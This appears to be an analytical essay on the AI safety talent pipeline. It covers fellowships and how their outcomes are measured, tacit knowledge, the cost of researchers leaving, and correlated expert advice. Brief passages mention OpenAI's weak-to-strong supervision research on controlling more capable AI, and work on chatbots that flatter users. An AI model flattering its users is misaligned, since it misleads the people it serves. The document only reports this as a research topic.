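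Collins later tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, but had never done their research. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists tried to identify which answers were Collins's. Seven of the nine could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The test was small, and Collins had needed many years of conversation to pass it, so it is weak evidence of what someone can learn in a few months.

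During a 2023 fellowship, the law professor Gabriel Weil worked on how courts could discourage AI companies from taking catastrophic risks. Ordinary damages can't do this if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to sue in. Weil proposed strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, together with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Because the proposal depends on courts being able to tell how a minor failure might resemble a disastrous one, he had to discuss this with people who can train models, though he didn't need to be able to train one himself.

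In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison described how physicists and engineers built radar together during the Second World War despite using different methods and meaning different things by the same words. He compared them to peoples who trade with each other in a simplified shared language. In such a "trading zone", the two sides only have to agree on what they are exchanging, and can want it for different reasons.

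Research on AI and biological weapons also combines several kinds of expertise. Biologists know which steps in making a virus are difficult, AI evaluators know which questions a model can answer, and forecasters know how to estimate the chance of rare events. Righetti's framework lets them exchange estimates as probabilities. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his estimates and gave similar medians, though with a lot of uncertainty. GovAI researchers also proposed STREAM, a standard format for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, so that specialists from different fields can read the same document.

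The weakness of such exchanges is that people can repeat a number without the reasons behind it. Someone who hears only of "12,000 expected deaths" might not realise that the figure depends on an assumed 10-point increase. Agreement between disciplines also doesn't prove that any of them is right. In another GovAI project, experts and forecasters expected language models to reach certain biological capabilities only after 2030, but models had already reached them.

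### Doctorates, short courses and conferences

A doctorate is the slowest way into the field. A department and usually a supervisor choose the student, who then spends about four to six years on one subject. Students gain enough expertise to contribute to research in one discipline, but whether they learn a second depends on the supervisor's interests and their own spare time. The United States and Canada produced at least 442 new AI PhDs in 2024. The figures don't show how many worked on safety, and there is no comparison group of similar people who skipped the doctorate.

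Many newcomers skip the PhD or haven't finished one yet. Of the 63 people in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 10% had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree of some kind.

Short courses are much easier to enter. One early AI alignment course, run from Cambridge at a cost of £440 per student, received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Only 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. The organisers compared participants' work before and after the course, so they could count how many changed career but not how many would have done so anyway.

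GovAI runs a more selective course on AI policy. The twelve-week course is part-time and online, with guided reading, workshops and seminars instead of an individual mentor. Sixteen people completed it in 2025, and 90% of those who answered the organisers' survey said they would strongly recommend it. This figure measures their satisfaction rather than what they learned.

BlueDot Impact, a large provider of courses on AI safety, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found no definition of such a role and no indication of how many graduates the percentage covers. She also quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's safety course, as saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

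Conferences are shorter still. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference over two days in Paris in February 2025. It brought together safety researchers and ethics researchers, who mostly write papers within their own group. A conference can introduce a security specialist to a lawyer, but neither will learn the other's subject in two days, and there is no continuing mentoring afterwards. IASEAI doesn't appear to have measured what participants gained or followed a comparison group. A simple check would be whether people who first met there wrote together more often afterwards than similar people who didn't attend.

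### Mentored fellowships

Fellowships fall between a course and a doctorate. A fellow spends a few months on a research project, usually under an experienced researcher. Three well-known programmes differ mainly in whom they admit:

| | MATS | GovAI | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Summer 2026 | 2025 | Summer 2023 |
| Subject | Mainly technical AI safety | AI governance | AI safety, for researchers from other disciplines |
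| Length | 12 weeks; about 75% stay for another 6 to 12 months | Three months | Three months |
| Places | 126 offers | 81 fellows in one passage, 74 in another | 18 fellows |
| Mentoring | About 100 mentors | A supervised project, plus seminars | 11 mentors; a few fellows worked alone |
| Reported outcome | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance after a year | Examples of later work, but no rate |

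All three organisers measured their own results, without a comparison group.

MATS pays its fellows $15,000 and gives them housing and $12,000 worth of computing power. It has trained 446 people in four years, and its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's internal records, gives the figures for 2026. A language model screened 2,203 applications and passed 1,991. Scores based on written criteria reduced these to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those. Offers went to 5.7% of applicants.

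For experimental research, the most popular track, research skills make up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The research part is then multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant who would get 80 out of 100 on every part therefore has a total of 80 with directly relevant experience, 74 with adjacent experience and 64 with distant experience. The rule may well help mentors find people who can start quickly, but it makes entry harder for the epidemiologists and lawyers who are also needed for a safety case.

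PIBBSS's organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), say that for the 2023 programme they looked mostly for people with a doctorate, or close to one, in fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Fellows read about AI risk, worked remotely for the first half and then shared an office in Prague. One used research on army ants to study what groups of AI systems might do together. Another tried to apply neuroscience methods to language models. Weil's work on liability also came out of the programme.

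One fellow reported that the neuroscience methods didn't transfer directly to artificial networks and that some might not work on them at all. This is useful to learn early, and a newcomer might not discover it from reading. The programme was better at attracting some disciplines than others, since most projects drew on natural systems and few on social ones. Running it for 18 fellows took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

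GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. It took 81 fellows, about one for every 220 applications, although some people probably applied more than once. It also gives one-year posts to a smaller group, 15 people in 2025, and sends some of them to work in a British government department or at the OECD. The people MATS interviewed considered this kind of experience essential for policy work. Much of what matters in policy work, such as knowing when a proposal has a chance of passing, has never been fully written down, and people learn it by working with others.

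### What the outcome figures mean

The reported success rates are not comparable. GovAI's 60% leaves out alumni in graduate school, in temporary jobs and in AI safety work other than governance, whom other programmes might count as successes. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including these three, and estimates in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay didn't run any of the programmes, but he judged each person's job quickly and without a formal definition. People who left the field may also be less likely to list the fellowship on their profile.

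Surveys have a similar problem. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS, one of the more open programmes, reported 46%. At that rate, if 80% of respondents worked on AI safety, the share of all alumni who did could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on what the others were doing.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show what the programme had changed. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, and people that determined might have entered the field anyway. In MATS's 2024 survey, about 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The often-quoted figure of 78% is for publications that would "possibly" or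 "probably" not have happened otherwise, so it combines two very different levels of likelihood.

In a reply to the audit, someone who appears to be Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner, rather than to find people who would never have entered it. That is a reasonable aim, but testing whether the programme achieves it still requires a comparison group, because many people find jobs within a year or two without help.

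The near-miss comparison suggested for grants would also work for training programmes such as MATS, which in summer 2026 made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose that two years later 80% of the first group and 60% of the second work on AI safety. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a 20-point gap, but it could easily produce a 10-point one. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the best applicants, who are far above the cut-off and may account for much of a programme's value.

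A second question is whether equally good candidates would otherwise have filled the jobs that fellows get. If so, the programme has helped the fellows without adding to the field. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. Employers could supply some by saying who else was on the shortlist.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving cites unpublished evidence from the funder's surveys, which suggest that earlier programmes had large effects on people now in the field. Coefficient Giving knows these programmes well, but it also paid for many of them, and outsiders can't check its internal evaluations of MATS.

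### Too few experienced mentors

The people MATS interviewed said too few senior researchers have time to supervise others. An organisation may be able to afford five juniors but have only one person who can guide them. It then hires someone who needs no guidance, which leaves promising beginners with nowhere to gain experience. Employers also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire would use up the little supervision they have. Several interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently.

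In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Assuming three equal rounds and two fellows per mentor, the programmes would need about 330 to 420 mentors at a time. That is around a third of the roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff counted at safety organisations in 2025. Some mentors work at universities outside that count, but the demand for mentors is clearly large.

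Enough people volunteer to mentor, but programmes consider too few of them good enough. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. According to the reply that appears to be Kidd's, mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

AI tools may make the problem worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, whereas juniors often accept it. The interviewees also expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If companies stop hiring beginners for that work, the next generation of mentors will have fewer places to learn.

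### Researchers, managers and policy staff

Most AI safety fellowships train researchers. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* counts about 20 research fellowships and seven for other work, such as journalism, policy placements and founding organisations. Together, the seven train about 300 people a year. Kairos and Constellation, the organisations behind the post, were advertising their own programme for non-researchers, so they had an interest in describing a shortage of them.

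The count alone is weak evidence of a shortage. The same post estimates that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so the fellowships train the two groups in roughly the same proportions. Employers' experience is more convincing. Research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for managers and organisers often attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the main requirements. These are anecdotes from the organisers' contacts, but Żurek also found that senior operations staff and research managers were hard to hire.

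Research management is a good use for interactional expertise. A manager has to understand a project well enough to notice that it has stalled or that two teams need to talk, but Żurek points out that this doesn't require being a great researcher. Safety cases need expertise in security, among other fields. Żurek cites an analysis in which almost half of the AI company jobs on one specialist job board called for information security skills, though very few programmes teach them.

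GovAI planned to open its 2026 summer fellowship to people with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising and operations. These fellows would learn about AI governance while doing a practical project instead of research.

### What universities reward

University researchers who want to combine disciplines may find it harder to get funding. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to a major Australian funding programme over five years. Applicants had labelled each proposal with one or more research fields, and the team measured how far apart those fields were, treating biology and law as further apart than two branches of biology. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after the team accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators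 and the type of university.

The study can't show why. Reviewers may distrust work that is partly outside their field, or proposals that combine distant fields may be weaker on average because they are harder to write. Either explanation would matter to someone planning a career.

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. The likely reasons for the lower output include the time it takes to learn another field and work with people from it, and the greater difficulty of getting interdisciplinary papers through peer review.

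Learning another discipline sets young researchers back before it helps them, because hiring committees can count papers immediately but citations take years to build up. Someone who spends a year learning enough law to judge safety cases may have little to show for it when their contract ends. Neither study was about AI safety, and machine-learning departments may be more welcoming now that their main conferences accept so much work on the subject. But computer scientists can publish safety work at those conferences without learning any law or risk analysis, so the conferences' growth doesn't reward researchers for learning other disciplines.

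### Whether fellowships spread expertise or reproduce their mentors' views

Supporters of fellowships say the programmes teach skills to people who could not otherwise have learned them. A less favourable view is that fellowships mainly produce more people who think like their mentors. Both could be true, since apprentices usually learn their teacher's methods and also the teacher's judgement about which problems matter.

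There is reasonable evidence that fellowships reach new people. Only 12.4% of the alumni in Clay's dataset had done another AI safety fellowship before. About half of MATS fellows are international, and around 10% of its alumni have helped found new organisations. Mentors can also benefit from working with fellows. One PIBBSS mentor told Nora and Dusan about learning a new theorem from a fellow, and another valued meeting people with unusual backgrounds.

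It is less clear how much of this is new skill. In a 2025 survey by MATS, alumni named better research or technical skills as a benefit 32 times, more than any other. But they named three benefits that help people get a job without making them better at the work 75 times in total: a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference.

MATS's selection process favours people who already share the programme's concerns. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ranking. A related analysis, MATS (2026), calls the score a cheap and effective screen and finds that references from AI safety organisations help applicants more than any other kind. An applicant who thinks the field has its priorities wrong would probably score poorly and might lack such references.

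Assessment during the programme could have the same effect. Mentors rate fellows on their skill in the subject, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their "mission alignment", according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The four ratings rise and fall together, and a single underlying score explains 60 to 70% of the variation. The ratings can't show whether mentors give high marks for mission alignment to fellows who do good research, or high marks for research to fellows who agree with them.

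Fellows usually work on something close to their mentor's research, so the choice of mentors largely determines the mix of topics studied. MATS deliberately includes some mentors for variety, which limits this effect, but it still chooses the mentors.

Most of this evidence is about who gets into fellowships, not whether their opinions change. Fellowships probably do spread research skills, but mostly among people who already agreed with their mentors about the risks. MATS already has applicants' rankings of AI risks, so it could test whether the programme also changes opinions by asking admitted and waiting-listed applicants to rank the same risks again two years later. If the fellows' rankings had moved closer to their mentors' and the other applicants' had not, the programme would be passing on opinions as well as skills.

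## What is lost when a researcher or a team leaves

A specialist takes years to train but can leave at a few weeks' notice. Papers, data and code usually stay behind, but unwritten know-how, unfinished projects, supervision, contacts with policymakers and the ability to review other people's work may be lost. How much the field loses depends on whether the person takes another job in it or gives up the subject.

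| What can be lost | If the researcher joins another safety team | If the researcher leaves the field |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | The old team loses it, but the field keeps it | The field loses whatever nobody else has learned |
| Unfinished projects | They may stall if the old employer keeps the code and data | They stall unless a colleague takes over |
| Supervision | Juniors at the old team need a new supervisor, while the new team gains one | Fewer juniors can get supervision |
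| Contacts with policymakers | They usually move with the person | Colleagues have to build them again |
| Ability to review others' work | It remains, but the new employer may restrict it | Fewer people can judge the work |

When estimating the demand for mentors, Żurek assumed that a mentor takes two fellows in each of three rounds a year. At that rate, when one mentor stops, six people a year need another mentor.

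When a researcher leaves, the field also loses a reviewer, which is easy to overlook because reviewing rarely appears on publication lists. Suppose only five people understand a new method for testing AI models well enough to find its mistakes. Two invented it and two work for the company that uses it. If the fifth leaves the field, an editor or a regulator has to choose between a reviewer with a stake in the answer and one who doesn't fully understand the method.

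### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working with others and don't fully write down. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a set of instructions, survives as long as someone keeps a copy and can read it. Tacit knowledge can be lost if the people who have it stop practising and teach no one.

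*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applied this distinction to the common belief that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. The physics is in textbooks, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a working weapon also takes skills that exist only in people. After perhaps two generations without any design or production, engineers could still build a bomb from the surviving documents, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

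*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, draws part of its evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

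The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. The country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war, so the delay can't be attributed to missing know-how alone.

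Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet its copy also took longer to build than the original. This suggests that a few well-placed people could not bring all the know-how home. Engineers and technicians probably held much of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but insisted that the programs didn't replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. The designers had an interest in presenting themselves as hard to replace, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the failed attempts to copy weapons quickly.

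The two sociologists acknowledge that a country starting again would know from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is. It could also borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons, and it might find a simpler route to a crude bomb.

#### Which parts of AI risk research are similar

Experimental work inside companies on the largest models is the closest parallel to weapons development. When a safety test gives a strange result, an experienced researcher may be able to tell whether it reflects a fault in the test, an effect of the model's training or a real danger. Much of that judgement comes from earlier mistakes that nobody published. Commercial secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn these skills, as military secrecy did with weapons. Some policy skills are similar, such as knowing which official can act on a warning and how to phrase it.

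Mathematical research depends less on tacit knowledge, because a trained reader can check a proof. Experiments on models that anyone can download also rely less on it, if the researchers publish their code and data. But in both cases, choosing a promising problem takes judgement that is hard to write down.

AI researchers can also relearn lost skills more easily than weapons designers, because they can run many small experiments and quickly see whether their judgement was right, while designers depended on rare and expensive nuclear tests. AI skills go out of date faster too. Skill with the language models of 2020 may be of limited use in 2026, so losing it matters less than losing the skill to maintain a weapon that stays in service for decades.

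### Collaborators after a sudden death

The loss from a departure is hard to measure because people often leave when something is already going wrong. If a researcher resigns from a failing project and the project then ends, the resignation may have made no difference. Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem because their timing is unrelated to how well the research was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. They were drawn from 10,349 American scientists who had won major prizes, received a lot of funding or citations, or met similar criteria. Of these, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, but the study excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. On average, the remaining scientists had died at 57 and had written papers with 47 medical school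 colleagues.

The team followed 5,267 of these coauthors, all faculty at American medical schools. They matched 5,064 of them with researchers who had similar career stages and publication records and had worked with comparable stars who were still alive. They weighted each paper by how often other researchers cited the journal it appeared in.

After the death, the coauthors' output was 8.2% lower than expected from the comparison group's record. For example, if both groups published 10 papers a year before the death, and afterwards the comparison group published 11 and the coauthors 10.1, the coauthors' loss would be 8.2%, even though they published more than before.

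Some of this loss is inevitable, because coauthors can no longer write papers with the scientist who died. Excluding joint papers from the count, the decline was still about 5%. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering. As a check, the team assigned false dates of death to the stars in the comparison group and found no effect.

An 8.2% loss of output across 47 coauthors equals the entire output of about four of them.

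On average, the coauthors had last published with the star nine years earlier, and close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than others. This is evidence against the explanation that research teams had lost a member with skills they needed. Coauthors who worked at the same institution as the star, or whose star had connections to the committees that award research grants, did not lose significantly more either.

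How closely a coauthor's topics matched the star's mattered more. The study's estimates imply a drop of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap, compared with 6 or 7% for the rest. (The paper's text gives 12.2% for the first group, which doesn't match its table.) Coauthors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they call the case for this circumstantial.

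The study included only former students who had gone on to faculty posts, so it doesn't measure what happens to students whose supervisor dies halfway through their doctorate. The effect on these students could be a larger loss for a young field that depends on a few mentors.

### The outsiders who arrive afterwards

A field can recover even if the people who worked in it don't. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed fields instead of coauthors after the deaths of a larger group of 452 leading life scientists. About half of them died after a long illness, but the main results also held for the sudden deaths alone.

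For every paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the team used software to find other papers on the same subject. The software compared titles, abstracts and expert-assigned keywords, and ignored authors and citations. For one paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, it found 72 others. The team treated each such group as a subfield, and compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive.

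In the affected subfields, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with. For a subfield with 100 papers a year, the changes would look roughly like this:

| Authors | Papers expected without the death | Papers after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators of the star | 11 | 8.7 |
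| Everyone else | 89 | 96.7 |
| Total | 100 | 105.4 |

The study estimates that the total rose by 5.2%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimate also leaves out the star's own papers, so the subfield lost more than these figures show.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work on the subject before. They addressed its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. But they didn't publish more overall. They apparently moved their effort from other subjects, so losses in other subfields partly offset the growth.

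Few stars had directly kept outsiders from entering. Of the 452 stars, only three had recently sat on the main committees that award grants, and another three had edited journals. Entry increased most where the star had been most eminent, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled much of the funding, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

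#### How both results can be true

The first study measures how a researcher's death affects coauthors, while the second measures its effect on the researcher's subject. A coauthor can lose a source of ideas and publish less for the rest of a career, while a stranger takes up the same questions and finds better answers. Someone who looked only at the coauthors would therefore see a permanent loss to science, even though the number of papers on the subject might show no loss.

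A subject benefits from a departure only if outsiders are able and willing to enter it. Medicine has many potential entrants, with more than 200,000 faculty at American medical schools alone. Interpretability research may also have many, because plenty of machine-learning researchers have the skills for it and most new safety papers already come from outside the dedicated organisations. Far fewer people could take over research on feeding the world after a nuclear war, where a small group has written most of the papers.

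Some AI safety research needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect insiders to take over more often in fields that depend on expensive equipment, and they warn against assuming that their results apply to industry. An outsider can't take over a study of a company's unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

Most people who leave AI safety jobs can still answer questions, finish papers and train people elsewhere, so a typical resignation should set the field back less than a death. A team's closure could do more damage than the loss of one star, because the colleagues who might have taken over leave at the same time. The studies measured publications, not advice to governments or the quality of reviews, so the 8.2% is at most a rough guide to the loss in publications.

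### Counting how many departures a field can survive

The truck factor measures dependence on individuals. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave more than half of a set of topics without a competent researcher. The term comes from software development, where programmers ask how many colleagues a truck would have to hit before a project stalled.

Imagine a field with eight topics and five researchers. Researcher A is the only person who can work on three of the topics, and B is the only one for two others. C, D and E can each work on all of the remaining three.

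| Who leaves | Topics with nobody left | Share of all topics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 37.5% |
| B | 2 | 25% |
| C and D | 0 | 0% |
| C, D and E | 3 | 37.5% |
| A and B | 5 | 62.5% |

The field has five researchers. No single departure affects more than half of the topics, but losing both A and B does, so the truck factor is two.

A little training would raise the truck factor to three. If D learned just one of A's topics, losing A and B would leave four topics without anyone. That is exactly half, and the threshold is more than half, so a third person would have to leave. But the higher truck factor would not show that four topics still depended on one person each.

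The truck factor also depends on how finely the topics are divided. Splitting each of the three shared topics into two would make 11 topics, and losing A and B would leave only five of them without a researcher. The smallest group whose departure left more than half without one would then be C, D and E, so the truck factor would again rise from two to three even though nobody had learned anything new.

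An estimate for AI risk research would therefore need an agreed list of topics, results for more than one way of dividing that list, and a test of competence. Someone who published on a topic in the past three years probably qualifies, but that test would count coauthors who only did the statistics and miss company staff whose work is secret. Asking researchers whom they would trust to review a paper or repeat an experiment would be slower but more accurate. The people they named would then have to confirm that they are still active and that their employers would let them do the work.

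The standard calculation also treats any combination of departures as equally possible, but colleagues often depend on the same employer or funder. If A and B work for the same company, one decision could remove both. Researchers could repeat the calculation with organisations in place of people to see how many closures the field could survive.

None of this information comes from a co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors from such a network to test whether chains of joint papers still connected the remaining researchers, but they did not test whether anyone could still do the work.

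### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system. A small model similar to GPT-2 labelled examples, and GPT-4 learned from those imperfect labels. GPT-4 generally did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with correct labels. The small model stood in for people who might one day have to supervise systems that outperform them.

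Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members to other groups.

Much of the expertise stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to work on similar problems, and Collin Burns, first author of the experiment on weak supervisors, also moved there. In 2025 both helped write a study on getting good performance from a model without any human labels, which is much the same problem. Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which has published little that outsiders could use to judge whether he continued the work.

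Some projects also continued at OpenAI. In June 2024 it published a method for finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors. It also published work on a model that helps people find errors in code. Both projects were probably well advanced before the team closed, so they show that OpenAI let people finish existing work, but not that it started equivalent new projects.

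John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment work after its previous leaders left, then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Junior researchers who stayed at OpenAI had lost two sets of leaders within three months. Schulman left Anthropic about six months later.

OpenAI lost more than the field did when Leike left. The field kept his expertise, but OpenAI no longer had a separate team with its own deadline and a public promise of computing power. Leike also lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models. If his complaint is accurate, however, the team lacked resources before he resigned, so his departure can't fully explain what OpenAI failed to do afterwards.

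### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI was the main employer in a much smaller subject, the mathematics of agent foundations, until it changed direction. In 2016 its researchers published a method an ideal reasoner could use to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this well because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

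In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most results from its newer research private by default, partly because they might speed up dangerous AI. Two years later it said this research had made too little progress and it would look for other approaches. At the start of 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders had come to believe that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time without a slowdown in AI development. The agent foundations researchers left that year, and some continued the work independently.

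A capable newcomer can still learn the published mathematics without meeting anyone from MIRI. The private research is harder to recover. Failed attempts can be useful because they show others which approaches to avoid, but someone who begins similar work now has no full record of what MIRI tried. The missing knowledge resembles the tacit knowledge MacKenzie describes, except that MIRI could have written much of it down.

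Agent foundations also seems less likely than interpretability to attract outsiders, because it has few obvious commercial uses and no longer has a large dedicated employer. In terms of the studies of scientists' deaths, the collaborators lost their base and no large group was ready to replace them.

But MIRI chose this change and moved the money and people to other work. It set up a team on the technical side of AI governance, and in 2025 its two best-known researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book for the general public on extinction from AI. Someone who agrees that the mathematics would not have been ready in time may think this was a good trade. The loss is serious only if the research had a real chance of success or would have helped with other problems.

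### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, the year after FHI did. Its papers remained available, but its training programme for economists lost its host institution.

In February 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, about half a dozen people who had worked on explaining the company's purpose to staff and the public. It moved them to other jobs, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. OpenAI kept the people and what they knew but no longer had a team with that task, a kind of loss that would not show up in a count of departures.

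The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and said he hoped to study poetry. He had worked on why chatbots flatter their users and on filters that block dangerous requests. Other people can continue both lines of work from the published papers, and Anthropic still has the team. But if he stays away from AI research, the field loses his supervision and reviewing, whereas it kept Leike's when he changed employers.

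These cases are too few and too different to show whether departures are becoming more common. They also come from organisations that attract press coverage. A university researcher whose contract ends may take the only expertise on a topic with them without anyone reporting it.

### Shared code, good records and overlapping posts

Sharing code is the easiest remedy, and it works best for experiments on public models. But a successor also needs the data, the version of the model, the settings, and a note of what failed and why. A company may withhold some of this for commercial reasons or because it could help someone misuse a model, but it can still keep complete records for its own staff.

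Preserving a field's knowledge takes more than keeping old data, because someone also has to be able to use it. Gusterson (2005) describes how, after nuclear testing ended, American weapons designers tried to train successors to look after weapons they could not test. They used simulations and went back to test data from the 1950s and 1960s, which had long sat in filing cabinets. They had to reinterpret the old results with modern physics and convert old computer programs. Even a new glue in an ageing weapon could make them unsure whether the weapon would still work.

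AI developers face a similar problem when they retire a model. Nobody can check a safety finding about a model that no longer runs anywhere. Keeping old models available to researchers would let newcomers repeat earlier experiments and learn from them.

Before anyone leaves, a team can test its records by asking a colleague to repeat someone else's result using only the files. Every question the colleague has to ask reveals something missing from the records. The team can write down a missing fact or setting, but if the answer is "you learn to recognise it", the colleague probably needs to work alongside the expert for a while.

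Overlapping posts give departing researchers time to hand over their work. If a new researcher starts three months before the old one leaves a three-year post, salary costs for the post rise by about 8%. The two can run experiments, supervise students and meet officials together, so that contacts don't depend on one person. Overlap is difficult when grants pay for only one salary, and impossible when someone resigns without warning. Long-term joint supervision and shared projects offer more protection because they don't require knowing the departure date.

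In a small field, having backup specialists means covering fewer topics. Ten people who can each cover two topics could cover 20 in total, but only 10 if each topic must have two specialists. Duplicating expertise makes most sense when it takes years to rebuild and people may need it urgently, such as expertise in judging whether a safety test has failed. A topic that many outsiders could take up within months needs less backup.

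A carefully chosen successor may also continue a mistaken approach. In the life sciences, newcomers brought fresh ideas after a star scientist died, but they seemed less likely to enter fields where the star's collaborators controlled the funding. An organisation could give a new researcher the old data and code and the freedom to change the research plan. It could also open part of the budget to applicants who never worked with the person who left.

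## How a small circle of experts affects judgement and advice

Experts who trained together, read the same books and depend on the same donors may make the same mistakes, even if none of them leaves the field. A government that consults 20 of them may learn little more than it would from three people who had reached their views independently. Critics say existential risk research and AI safety research have this problem.

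### Why 100 experts can count as three

Suppose a government asks n experts to estimate the same quantity and averages their answers. Each answer is the truth plus an error. Let σ² be the variance of each expert's error (its average squared size) and r the correlation between any two experts' errors. When r is 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and when r is 1, all the experts make the same error.

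The variance of the average comes from the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) overlaps between pairs of experts:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors were independent, m experts would give an average with a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts consulted | Effective number if r = 0.15 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
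|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 6.7 | 3.3 |

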